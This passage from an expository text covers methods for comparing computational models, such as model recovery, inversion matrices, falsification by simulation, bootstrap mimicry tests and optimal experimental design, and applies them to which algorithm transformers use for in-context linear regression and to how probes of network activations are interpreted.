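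Another popular measure, the Akaike information criterion, adds a penalty of 2 points per parameter, regardless of the number of trials. Under this criterion, the combined model would need to make the data only about 7.4 times as probable. Statisticians disagree about which penalty is best. Wilson and Collins don't take a side, but they suggest trying different criteria on simulated data if the first one often picks the wrong model.

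### Model recovery

For the recovery test, Wilson and Collins simulated each of the five models 100 times, with new random parameters each time. They fitted all five models to every simulated data set and recorded which had the lowest BIC. Each row of the confusion matrix below covers the data simulated from one model and shows the percentage of data sets for which each of the five had the lowest BIC.

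| Model that made the data | Random | Win-stay-lose-shift | Rescorla–Wagner | Choice kernel | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescorla–Wagner | 34 | 12 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice kernel | 35 | 9 | 0 | 54 | 1 |
| Combined | 14 | 4 | 26 | 26 | 30 |

With perfect recovery, every number on the diagonal would be 100. Here the method misclassified a Rescorla–Wagner learner as a random responder about a third of the time, even with 1,000 trials and a known list of candidate models.

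The simulated parameters explain much of this. Wilson and Collins drew $\beta$ and $\beta_c$ from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so about 39% of values fall below 0.5. At $\beta = 0.5$, a learner whose values have settled near 0.2 and 0.8 chooses machine 2 on about 57% of trials. A random responder with the same bias makes almost identical choices, and it scores better on BIC because it has one parameter fewer.

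Wilson and Collins then added 1 to every $\beta$ and $\beta_c$, which made the simulated choices less noisy, and ran the test again. Correct verdicts rose from 54% to 94% for the Rescorla–Wagner model, from 54% to 93% for the choice kernel and from 30% to 72% for the combined model. The task and the candidate models were unchanged, so whether an experiment can separate two models also depends on the parameter values. They advise researchers to simulate the range of values they find when they fit real participants.

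Parameter recovery is a separate check of whether fitting a model to its own simulated data returns the parameters that produced them. Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, compared twelve models of how people revise their estimates of the risk of misfortune. For the model that did best across all 123 participants, the true and recovered values of its two learning parameters correlated at 0.92 and 0.82. Correlations this high make the estimates credible if the model is right, but they don't show that it is, because a model with accurate parameter recovery can still have a rival that mimics it.

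Researchers can also use model recovery to identify which participants they can learn from. In *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings*, Poublan-Couzardot, Lecaignard and colleagues (2023) studied the brain's electrical response to an unexpected tone. One explanation is that neurons that respond to the common tone adapt and respond less, so the rare tone produces a larger response. Another is that the brain keeps a statistical model of the tones and responds when it has to revise that model.

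Their simulations showed that the comparison could separate such accounts only when the signal was strong enough relative to the noise. Among participants whose data met that standard, adaptation better explained the early part of the response, from 90 milliseconds after the tone to between 150 and 190 milliseconds. Bayesian learning better explained a later part, from around 170 to 220 milliseconds. An earlier comparison had averaged the signal over time, so it could not have detected this difference in timing.

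### How far to trust a verdict

A confusion matrix gives the probability that a model comparison selects each model, given the model that generated the data. With real data, we know which model the comparison selected and want the probability that this model generated the data. Bayes' rule lets us calculate that probability from the confusion matrix.

Suppose a comparison between two models attributes data from A to A 90% of the time, but also attributes data from B to A 40% of the time. If the models were equally probable beforehand, then

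$$P(A \mid \text{verdict } A) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69.$$

The same calculation for a verdict in favour of B gives $0.6/(0.6+0.1)$, or about 0.86. The method identifies A correctly more often than B, but its verdicts for B are more trustworthy because it rarely picks B when A is right. The starting probabilities also matter. If A had only a 20% chance of being right beforehand, a verdict for A would be right just 36% of the time.

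Wilson and Collins call the full table of these reversed probabilities an inversion matrix. In their noisier simulation, the method always identified the random responder correctly. But it also selected that model for many data sets generated by other models, so the selection was right only 54% of the time. It identified the combined model in only 30% of cases, but when it did select that model, it was right 97% of the time. This happens because BIC penalises extra parameters. When the data are noisy, it can select a simple model even if a complex one generated them, and it selects the complex model only if the better fit outweighs the penalty.

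### Whether the winner can produce the behaviour

The best of the models compared may still be a bad model. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, distinguish between predicting behaviour and generating it. A model predicts well if it assigns high probability to each next choice, given everything the participant has done so far. It generates the behaviour if it shows the same patterns when it runs on its own. They compare a model that predicts well but can't generate the behaviour to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which beats chance but can't simulate the weather.

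Palminteri and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a simulated learner that chose between two symbols, one rewarded with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. After 15 trials the symbols swapped roles. The learner updated its values as the Rescorla–Wagner model does, with some noise in the values. They then fitted two simpler models to the learner's choices: win-stay-lose-shift and a repetition model, which repeats its last choice with a fixed probability. The repetition model fitted better. But when they simulated both models with their best-fitting parameters, the repetition model could not follow the swap, because it ignores reward.

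A model that simply repeats the learner's last choice can fit the data better than win-stay-lose-shift. A learner that has settled on the better symbol still goes unrewarded on a fifth of its trials, and it usually chooses the same symbol again. Win-stay-lose-shift predicts a switch after every unrewarded trial, while the repetition model correctly predicts that the learner will stay. When the learner does switch, the repetition model is wrong once and then predicts the new symbol, because the fitting procedure supplies the learner's actual last choice before every prediction. In a simulation, the model can only repeat its own choices.

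Palminteri and colleagues conclude that researchers should reject a model that can't reproduce the effect they want to explain, however well it fits. They describe an experiment in which people saw sequences of tilted patterns and judged which of two categories each sequence came from. The variation in their judgements could have come from noise in weighing up the evidence or from noise in choosing the response. The models of these two explanations each had a single noise parameter, so a penalty for parameters could not favour either. The model with noise in the response predicts the same variability for short and long sequences, but people's judgements varied more for longer ones, as the model with noise in the weighing predicts.

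They surveyed recent studies of learning and decision-making and found that up to 82% of those with computational models did not report simulations of this kind. This is a serious gap if the aim is to explain a capacity, because that means explaining what a system can produce.

They also hold that only rejections are final, since later findings may overturn whichever model survives. Another of their simulations complicates me-too rejection. They fitted the noisy learner's choices with an ordinary learning model that lacked the noise, and with a model that bases each choice on a weighted average of recent choices. Only the ordinary learning model followed the swap, but the choice-history model fitted better. The learner's noise made successive choices depend on one another in a way that the ordinary learning model couldn't reproduce. Each model therefore failed to reproduce one effect. Rejecting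 every model that fails somewhere would discard the ordinary learning model, which differs from the truth only in lacking the noise, so the researcher has to decide which effect the model is meant to explain.

A model can also fail by performing the task too well. In another simulation by Wilson and Collins, one of three pictures appears on each trial and determines which of three buttons is rewarded. Button 1 is correct for two of the pictures and button 3 for the other. A "blind" learner ignores the pictures and learns only which button is rewarded most often, so it can't do better than two-thirds correct. A "state-based" learner uses the pictures but chooses so noisily that its accuracy also levels off at around two-thirds.

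The state-based model gave higher probabilities to the blind learner's choices than to those of a state-based learner because the blind learner was less noisy. But when Wilson and Collins simulated the state-based model with the parameters fitted to the blind learner, it scored much better than the blind learner had. The simulation showed that the model had an ability the learner lacked, which the high likelihood had hidden.

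### Measuring mimicry directly

BIC measures flexibility by counting parameters, but two models with the same number of parameters can differ in how many patterns they can fit. Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*, offer a way to measure how well two particular models imitate each other. The basic method has five steps:

1. Fit models A and B to the observed data.
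2. Use each fitted model to simulate many new data sets.
3. Fit both models to every simulated data set.
4. Record how much better A fits than B each time. This gives one distribution of differences for data from A and another for data from B.
5. See which distribution the difference in the observed data is more likely to have come from.

Suppose A is so flexible that its log-likelihood is typically 4 points higher than B's even when B generated the data, and 12 points higher when A did. If the distributions of this difference have similar spreads in the two cases, an observed advantage of 5 points for A is evidence for B. We don't need to count parameters, because the simulations show how much of an advantage A's flexibility gives it.

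*Decision Criteria for Model Comparison Using the Parametric Bootstrap Cross-Fitting Method* (Schultheis and Singhaniya) treats the last step as a classification problem, and *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method* (Schultheis and Naidu, 2014) extends the approach to more than two models. The bootstrap takes its parameter values from the data at hand, which avoids simulating an irrelevant range, but it shows how the models compare only near those values.

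Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004), in *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, compare two models with a technique they call landscaping. They draw parameters from across model A's whole range, simulate a data set for each draw, and fit both A and B to it. Each data set becomes a point on a graph, with A's fit on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. Points above the diagonal are data sets that A generated but B fits better. A second graph does the same for data from B. Researchers can then place real data on these graphs to see whether the experiment was likely to distinguish the models.

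They used it on theories of forgetting, which predict the proportion $y$ of items people still remember after time $t$. The exponential model is $y = ae^{-bt}$ and the hyperbolic model is $y = a/(a+t^b)$. The power-exponential model, $y = ae^{-bt^c}$, adds a third parameter. The sum of exponentials, $y = a_1e^{-b_1t} + a_2e^{-b_2t} + a_3$, has five, and its supporters interpret the three terms as separate memory stores that fade quickly, slowly or not at all.

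Navarro and colleagues gathered 77 data sets from 16 studies. Across 72 of them, the average log-likelihood was −60 for the exponential model, −38 for the hyperbolic, −36 for the power-exponential and −31 for the sum of exponentials. The exponential model did clearly worse than the hyperbolic, which has the same number of parameters. The order of the other three is much less certain, because the model that fits best also has the most parameters. Navarro and colleagues add that an experiment with only three or four retention intervals is virtually useless for telling these models apart, because any reasonable curve will pass close to so few points.

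The same case shows that a model can be more flexible than researchers realise. An earlier version of the sum of exponentials allowed $a_1+a_2+a_3$ to exceed 1, so it could predict that people remember more items than they saw. Navarro and colleagues found that this had inflated the model's fit, and they added a limit on the total.

They also warn that averaging over participants can distort the shape of a curve. Suppose half the participants forget according to $e^{-t}$ and the other half according to $e^{-0.1t}$. Their average is $0.5e^{-t}+0.5e^{-0.1t}$, which is what the sum of exponentials predicts for one person with two memory stores. The averaged data would fit the two-store theory perfectly, although each participant has only one store.

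### Designing an experiment to separate models

Researchers can also use simulation to find an experiment that would separate two models. For example, one model might predict that the proportion of items people remember after $t$ hours follows the hyperbolic curve $1/(1+t)$, while another predicts the exponential curve $2^{-t}$. After half an hour they predict 67% and 71%, after one hour both predict 50%, and after four hours they predict 20% and 6%. A test at one hour could not separate these curves however many people took part, but a test at four hours could do so with a modest number of items. A test after a month would reveal little because both models predict that people will have forgotten almost everything.

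Researchers don't know a real model's parameters in advance. An exponential curve with a slower rate of forgetting could also give 20% at four hours, so the researcher has to consider each model's whole range of plausible parameters and may need tests at several times. In optimal experimental design, the researcher scores each possible experiment by how far apart the models' predictions are likely to be, averaged over the parameters, and runs the experiment with the highest score.

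In *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung used adaptive experiments with human participants to distinguish between power, exponential and hyperbolic models of forgetting. They scored each possible test by mutual information, the amount its result was expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is right. After each result, they updated the models' probabilities and used them to choose the next test.

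Such scores are hard to calculate for complicated models, whose likelihoods may have no usable formula. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find good experiments for any model that can generate simulated data. Most algorithms proposed to explain a neural network meet this condition, since researchers can write them as programs and run them.

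### Rivals that nobody listed

All these methods compare models from a given list, and none can add a missing rival. Wilson and Collins note that infinitely many other models remain outside any comparison, and they think it unlikely that any such list contains the process that produced a person's behaviour. Even the 97% in their inversion matrix holds only if one of the five models generated the data.

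Simulating the winning model gives some protection against the possibility that every candidate is wrong. In Palminteri and colleagues' symbol-swapping task, neither of the first two candidates had generated the data, but the comparison still produced a winner. Simulating that winner showed that something was missing, but not what. If it had reproduced every pattern the researchers examined, the simulation would not have revealed the problem.

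For Sternberg's memory search task, a recovery test between his serial model and the parallel models that his data ruled out could have produced an almost perfect confusion matrix, and an optimal design would have distinguished them even more clearly. Neither would have revealed the limited-resource parallel model that mimics the serial one, because someone had to think of that model before it could be included in the comparison.

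## Evidence from outputs: which algorithm in-context learning uses

Leaving out a rival can change which explanation a comparison favours. The favoured explanation of in-context learning has changed since 2022, largely because researchers added candidates. In-context learning is a network's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. After "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a language model will probably continue with "maison" without being asked to translate into French. Its weights stay fixed while it reads the prompt, so anything it learns from the examples must be in its activations. Several well-known algorithms could turn examples into predictions without changing the weights. For one simple task, researchers can calculate exactly what each algorithm would predict and compare that with a trained transformer's output.

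In the linear regression task, each prompt lists pairs of an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, then ends with a new input whose answer the network must predict. In the simplest case, $w$ is the slope of a line. In the experiments, $x$ and $w$ are usually lists of 8 to 20 numbers, and $w \cdot x$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer it from the examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends linear regression as a test case because statisticians already know the natural solutions.

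### The candidate algorithms

Most of the candidates reduce the squared error on the examples, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$. Gradient descent starts from $w_0 = 0$ and repeatedly moves downhill, with a step size $\eta$:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \sum_i (w_k x_i - y_i)x_i.$$

Least squares goes directly to the lowest point. If $X$ is the table of inputs, with one example per row, and $y$ is the list of answers, the solution is

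$$w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

which for a single slope is just $\sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$. Ridge regression adds a constant $\lambda$ before inverting, $w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$, and so pulls the estimate towards zero. This is sensible when the answers are noisy and large slopes are rare.

The hard part of least squares is the inverse. The iterative Newton method approximates it with multiplications and subtractions. Writing $S$ for $X^\top X$, it improves a guess $M_k$ at the inverse of $S$:

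$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y.$$

A network could also have memorised the slopes $w_1, \dots, w_D$ from its training data. It would then use their average, weighted by each slope's probability given the examples, $\sum_j p(w_j \mid \text{examples})\, w_j$.

Least squares and one step of gradient descent can give the same answer by coincidence. Starting from $w = 0$ with step size $\eta$, one step gives $\eta\sum x_i y_i$, which equals the least-squares answer whenever $\sum x_i^2 = 1/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.2$ and the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the gradient is $-(2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = -10$, so one step gives $w = 2$, and least squares also gives $10/5 = 2$. With (1, 2) and (3, 6), the gradient is $-20$ and the step gives 4, while least squares still gives 2.

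The table adds the other candidates and a third prompt with a slope of 1.6. The Newton candidate runs three iterations from $M_0 = 0.05$, and the memorising network is assumed to have been trained on only the slopes 1 and 2, equally often, with noise of variance 1.

| Estimated slope | (1, 2), (2, 4) | (1, 2), (3, 6) | (1, 1.6), (3, 4.8) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One gradient step, $\eta = 0.2$ | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.20 |
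| Least squares | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.45 |
| Newton, three iterations | 1.80 | 1.99 | 1.59 |
| Average over memorised slopes | 1.92 | 1.99 | 1.73 |

The same coincidence can occur when a prompt contains many inputs. If they vary equally in all directions, $X^\top X$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so one gradient step with a well-chosen size gives nearly the least-squares answer.

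Gradient descent and Newton's method are harder to tell apart. On the second prompt, gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 gives slopes of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, halving the remaining error each time. Newton's method from $M_0 = 0.05$ starts at 1 and then gives 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, because each iteration squares the remaining fraction of the error. After $k$ iterations, it exactly matches gradient descent after $2^k$ steps. This also holds in several dimensions if Newton's method starts from $\eta$ times the identity matrix. We therefore can't distinguish the two methods from the answers alone unless something limits the number of steps.

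### Matching the finished answer

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, began by proving that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out one step of gradient descent on an example, and that with other weights it can compute an exact ridge update for one example. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, later showed that two layers of a simplified attention can perform one Newton iteration for inverting a matrix. These proofs show only that a transformer could implement each candidate algorithm, so they don't give a reason to prefer one over another.

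Akyürek and colleagues then trained transformers on regression prompts of 40 pairs each. Their main network had 16 layers, and the inputs in the main comparison had eight dimensions. They measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and each candidate's. They also collected the network's predictions on many new inputs after the same examples, found the $w$ that best fitted those predictions, and compared it with the candidate's $w$.

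On prompts without noise, the network's predictions matched those of least squares with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. They were much further from the predictions of a single gradient step, one pass of gradient descent through the examples, or methods that average the answers of the nearest inputs. Prompts with fewer than eight examples were the most informative, because many different $w$ then fit the examples perfectly, and methods that fit them equally well can still predict different answers for the next input. By convention, least squares picks the smallest such $w$, and the network's predictions matched the ones this $w$ gives.

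The researchers distinguished least squares from ridge regression by adding noise to the answers. Ridge regression then matched the model's outputs best, with a $\lambda$ that rose with the noise. This $\lambda$ was the Bayes-optimal value, which is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weights.

These are good tests of which estimate the network produces, but they provide little evidence about how it computes that estimate. Gradient descent from zero also converges to the smallest least-squares solution, given a small enough step size and enough steps. The comparison included only one step or one pass of gradient descent, so it could reject those versions but not a longer run. It also didn't include Newton's method. Akyürek and colleagues themselves place this result at Marr's computational level.

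The best-matching algorithm also depended on the network's depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. The one-layer result is weak evidence for gradient descent because the match was poor, though better than for the alternatives.

Probes, small models trained to read variables from a network's activations, gave little help in distinguishing gradient descent from ridge regression, because the researchers had chosen quantities that they expected variants of both algorithms to compute. The probes could recover $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares $w$ from around layer 12, and did much worse on a control network that had no need to learn in context.

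### One attention layer and one gradient step

The case for gradient descent became much more specific with von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They used linear attention, which leaves out the exponential formula that turns scores into weights adding up to 1. After one gradient step from zero, the prediction for a new input $x_q$ is

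$$\eta \sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x_q).$$

A linear attention head computes this sum if position $i$ has the score $x_i \cdot x_q$ and the value $\eta y_i$. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6) and a new input of 5, the scores are 5 and 15, so the head returns $0.2 \times (2 \times 5 + 6 \times 15) = 20$. This equals the slope of 4 from the table times the input of 5.

To see whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer, mostly on prompts of ten examples with ten dimensions, and tuned the step size of gradient descent to minimize its error. On 10,000 new tasks, the layer and gradient descent had the same error and made almost the same predictions. The researchers acknowledged that the algorithms could still differ, so they ran more tests. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer's error grew just as gradient descent's did. Applying the layer repeatedly,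 with a damping factor, reduced the error as repeated gradient steps would. They also averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones, after correcting for scale, and the averaged weights worked equally well.

The larger inputs distinguish one gradient step from least squares for the same reason that replacing (2, 4) with (3, 6) does in the small example. An exact least-squares solver would have stayed accurate when the scale changed. The layer's failure to do so, together with the match between the weights, is strong evidence that it uses gradient descent. However, a single layer of linear attention can add up products but can't divide, so it couldn't have computed the exact formula. The result may therefore reflect this architecture more than in-context learning in general.

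Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, which is evidence against their using plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they called GD++ matched the deeper networks. At each step, GD++ also replaces every input $x$ with $(I - \gamma S)x$. For a small $\gamma$, this shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most, so later steps make progress in every direction.

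GD++ also matched the trained networks on inputs of unusual sizes. But for the five-layer network, the researchers tuned a step size and a $\gamma$ for every layer, adding ten parameters in total. Those extra parameters make a good match less surprising, and a model-recovery test would measure by how much. The check on the weights was also weaker for this network, because averaging its trained and hand-built weights raised the error.

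### Progress from layer to layer

If many methods end at the same answer, it makes sense to compare how fast they approach it. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, using an ordinary 12-layer transformer trained on up to 40 in-context examples with 20 dimensions. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained a new readout at every layer, so each layer gave its own prediction. For each layer, they found the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient steps whose errors were most similar to that layer's errors.

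Similarity alone barely separated the candidates. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transformer's errors had a similarity of 0.991 with Newton's method and 0.957 with gradient descent. The trend across layers separated them more clearly. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The small example explains this difference, because three more Newton iterations there multiply the matching number of gradient steps by eight.

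Fu and colleagues also made the inputs badly conditioned, with a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half. Gradient descent converges slowly on such data. If the squared error has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a step size above 0.02 makes the estimate diverge in the steep direction. With a step size of 0.01, each step removes only 1% of the remaining error in the flat direction. Newton's method slows down far less because it estimates the inverse of $S$, which corrects for the curvature.

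The transformer still performed like 21 Newton iterations, as it had on well-conditioned inputs. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps, or more than 160 for each of the 12 layers. The steep directions changed at random from one prompt to the next, so the network couldn't have learned a single correction during training that worked for every prompt.

This is good evidence against ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer, and it uses the information that Anderson thought psychologists lacked, a known limit on what the system can do in the time available. It is much weaker evidence for Newton's method. BFGS, another method that builds up an estimate of the curvature, followed the same linear trend, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature as well as slope. According to a footnote, later work found a variant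 of gradient descent that mimics Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly, so the dispute is now partly about what to call gradient descent.

They also proved that a transformer can perform $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers, by constructing one that performs one iteration in each of the middle layers. The trained network progressed about three times as fast, so it can't have been running that construction as written.

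The method can at least distinguish a different kind of learner. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads examples one at a time and keeps a limited memory of them. Its errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent, which updates after each example (a similarity of 0.954, against 0.920 for Newton's method). Both the LSTM and online gradient descent also did better on recent examples than on early ones.

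### Objections from pretrained language models

All these networks had been trained only on regression prompts or similar tasks. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that such results show only what a transformer can learn when it is trained specifically to learn in context. Language models are trained on ordinary text and learn in context without being directly trained to do so.

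Shen and colleagues' most general argument is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. If in-context learning were exactly equivalent to such a method, shuffling the examples would not change the model's output. But when the researchers gave LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, eight labelled news items in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied. Some versions of gradient descent do depend on order because they don't process all the examples at once. The researchers tested two common variants, SGD and Adam, and the model was more sensitive to order than either.

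This rules out an exact match with any method that ignores order, but shuffling can't separate second-order methods from gradient descent. Least squares, ridge regression and Newton's method all use the examples only through $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$, which are also sums over the examples and so don't depend on their order. The network could still be running one of these methods imprecisely, treating some positions in the prompt slightly differently from others.

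Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning, in which gradient descent changes the model's weights. They either put up to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples and left them out of the prompt. They compared accuracy and the ten tokens the model rated most probable to come next. These top ten tokens overlapped more between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between in-context learning and fine-tuning.

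Fine-tuning on eight examples was also less accurate than in-context learning in most settings. With 512 examples, the accuracy of fine-tuning rose from 42% to 69% on the news items and from 49% to 75% on film-review sentiment. In-context learning apparently makes better use of a handful of examples than fine-tuning does, perhaps because the model identifies a task it can already do.

The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the whole model. But Akyürek et al. and von Oswald et al. had proposed that it performs gradient descent on a small implicit model inside the activations. Shen et al. tried to test this too, by fine-tuning only one set of attention weights in a middle or a deep layer. Neither choice matched in-context learning, but the researchers couldn't search all the possible sub-models, so another could still match.

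A further objection is that the matrices in the hand-built construction are mostly zeros, while LLaMA's are not. This is less persuasive, because von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of those matrices matter, so a network could run the same algorithm with quite different weights.

### Memorised tasks and general rules

Most of the regression experiments drew a new $w$ for every prompt, so the network had nothing to memorise. When the set of training tasks is limited, memorising becomes a serious rival explanation. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared two predictors. The memorising predictor averages over the $D$ tasks in the training set, as in the last row of the table. The generalising predictor allows for every task that could have been in the set, which for linear regression amounts to ridge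 regression.

They trained transformers on different numbers of tasks and checked at many points in training which predictor the outputs resembled. With few tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising predictor, and with many tasks like the generalising one. With intermediate numbers of tasks, a network often generalised first and then drifted towards memorising as training went on.

To explain this, Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two predictors, $P_M M + P_G G$, where the weights add up to 1 and depend on the number of training steps $N$:

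$$\ln\frac{P_M}{P_G} = cN^{1-a}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,(K_M^{\,b} - K_G^{\,b}).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. The memorising predictor must store a list of tasks, so its complexity grows with $D$. Early on, the complexity term dominates, and training favours the simpler, generalising predictor. The memorising predictor's advantage in fit grows with $N$ and can eventually outweigh its extra complexity. The BIC has a similar trade-off between fit and parameters, but here the trade-off describes what training does to the network.

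The formula has three free parameters, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Across 72 sets of conditions, covering regression and two other tasks, its predictions were close to the networks' outputs, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression (1 would be perfect). The formula also makes a testable prediction about when networks switch to memorising. The switch should happen when the two terms are equal, so the time before it should be proportional to the ratio of complexity to fit, raised to the power $1/(1-a)$. If $a$ were 0.5, doubling that ratio would quadruple the time. The researchers tested this on a simpler task, guessing the mix of balls in an urn. The time grew faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, as predicted, although the last two switches deviated from the predicted curve.

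At the extremes, these outputs are good evidence of whether a network memorises or generalises. They don't show how a network computes the ridge answer, so they don't settle whether it uses gradient descent or Newton's method. In the middle range, they don't show that the network contains both predictors and averages them. On the third prompt in the table, for example, an equal mixture of the memorised average (1.73) and ridge regression (1.45) gives a slope of 1.59, but so do three Newton iterations. Wurgaft and colleagues also note that their model so far covers only prompts from the training tasks. New tasks would be a harder test, because a memorising network has no correct answer stored for them.

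### Newer candidates and tests

Work from 2026 has made the exact formula a candidate again. Earlier studies of regression had mostly found something like gradient descent, according to *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026). For a single slope, the exact formula divides $\sum x_i y_i$ by $\sum x_i^2$, and linear attention cannot do this division. Layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector by its own spread, can. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that the ridge construction by Akyürek and colleagues already used this trick, which also lets a transformer with linear attention compute the closed-form answer approximately. A small change to the architecture can therefore make a rival explanation possible after it had seemed ruled out.

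Deliberately misleading examples might also help tell the candidate algorithms apart. If a transformer ran a textbook algorithm, examples designed to fool one should fool the other. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that such attacks transfer poorly between transformers and classical algorithms. But they also transfer poorly between transformers that differ only in their random starting point, so a failed transfer might reflect quirks of one network rather than a different algorithm.

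*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) argues that proofs of what transformers can implement never tested whether the probabilities they actually produce are Bayesian. The paper uses tasks with a known Bayesian optimum and compares the network's probabilities with it. The tasks require inferring which class of hypotheses the examples come from, which means averaging over all the parameter values within each class. This comparison is stricter than finding which of several predictors best matches the network, because the Bayesian predictor can be the best match and still differ measurably from the network. Even an exact match would not show which steps produced the probabilities.

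*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) tries to combine the Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts. It describes inference as a procedure that adapts from layer to layer and, with the help of the MLP layers, goes well beyond curvature-corrected gradient descent. But its theory leaves out ordinary softmax attention and pools the examples, ignoring their order, so it can't yet explain why shuffling the examples in a prompt changes a language model's answer.

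## Evidence from decoding: board states or collections of heuristics

Algorithms that always give the same answers can still compute different intermediate values, and researchers can look for those values inside a neural network, usually with a probe. A probe is a small model trained to predict some variable, such as the colour of the disc on one square of a game board, from the network's activations at one layer. To train it, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations and label each recording with the variable's true value. They then score the probe on inputs they kept out of the training.

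A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations $x$ for each possible label and turns the sums into probabilities, $p = \text{softmax}(Wx)$. A nonlinear probe passes the activations through an extra layer first, so it can learn more complicated relationships.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Even when a probe decodes a variable with 99% accuracy, there are at least three possible explanations. The network may compute the variable and use it to produce its output. It may carry the information as a by-product that no later step uses. Or the activations may hold only the information needed to compute the variable, and the probe does the computing.

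For example, suppose one unit of a network holds a bit A, another holds a bit B, and nothing in the network combines them. A nonlinear probe can learn to compute A XOR B perfectly, even though the network never does. A linear probe can't, because no weighted sum of A and B is high when exactly one of them is 1 and low otherwise.

A linear probe's success is therefore better evidence that the network, rather than the probe, computed the information, but it can still mislead. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe could learn that the embedding of "walk" goes with "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence.

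Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, retagged the text accordingly and trained the same kind of probe on the result. "Walk" might now be an adjective wherever it appears. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the score shows how far a probe can get by memorising words. They defined selectivity as

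$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

In their tagging experiments, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy.

Random labels can be a poor comparison, though. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task, so the best model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. Measuring selectivity this way assumes that activations contain nothing that helps with random tags, but each word keeps the same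 random tag throughout, so activations that identify the word do help.

A good control therefore has to test for the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

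### Dead salmon and untrained networks

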